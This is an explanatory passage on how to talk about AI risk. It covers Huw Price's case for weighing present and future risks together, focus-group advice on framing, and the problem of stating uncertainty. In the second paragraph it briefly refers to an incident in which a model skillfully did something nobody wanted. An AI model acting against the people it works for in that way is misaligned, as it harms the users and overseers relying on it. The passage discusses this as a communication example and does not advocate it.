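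In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), the philosopher Huw Price rejected the choice between present and future AI risks. He was answering a *Nature* editorial that told people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Price asked why people shouldn't care about both kinds of risk and the connections between them. The worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be to deserve attention, as both his title and the formula for precautions imply.

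Based on its focus groups, Engagious similarly recommends starting with current problems, moving to a real incident such as the one at Hugging Face, and only then describing possible catastrophes and the rules that might prevent them. Such an incident is useful because the model skillfully did something nobody wanted, so the example doesn't prompt the objection that AI is too clumsy to be dangerous. Participants in the July groups supported the proposed rules whether or not they worried about catastrophe, so a speaker may be able to win support for testing without persuading people that AI could cause extinction.

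Uncertainty is harder to state for AI risk than for the weather. A forecaster who gives a 10% chance of rain can compare thousands of such forecasts with what happened, whereas a 10% chance of extinction is one person's judgement and may sound more exact than it is. A speaker can be more precise about what people have already observed. For example, the AI Security Institute published the success rate of the model Mythos Preview in a simulated attack, with a caveat about well-defended networks. Other testers could check the rate, and readers could see from the caveat where the warning might not apply.
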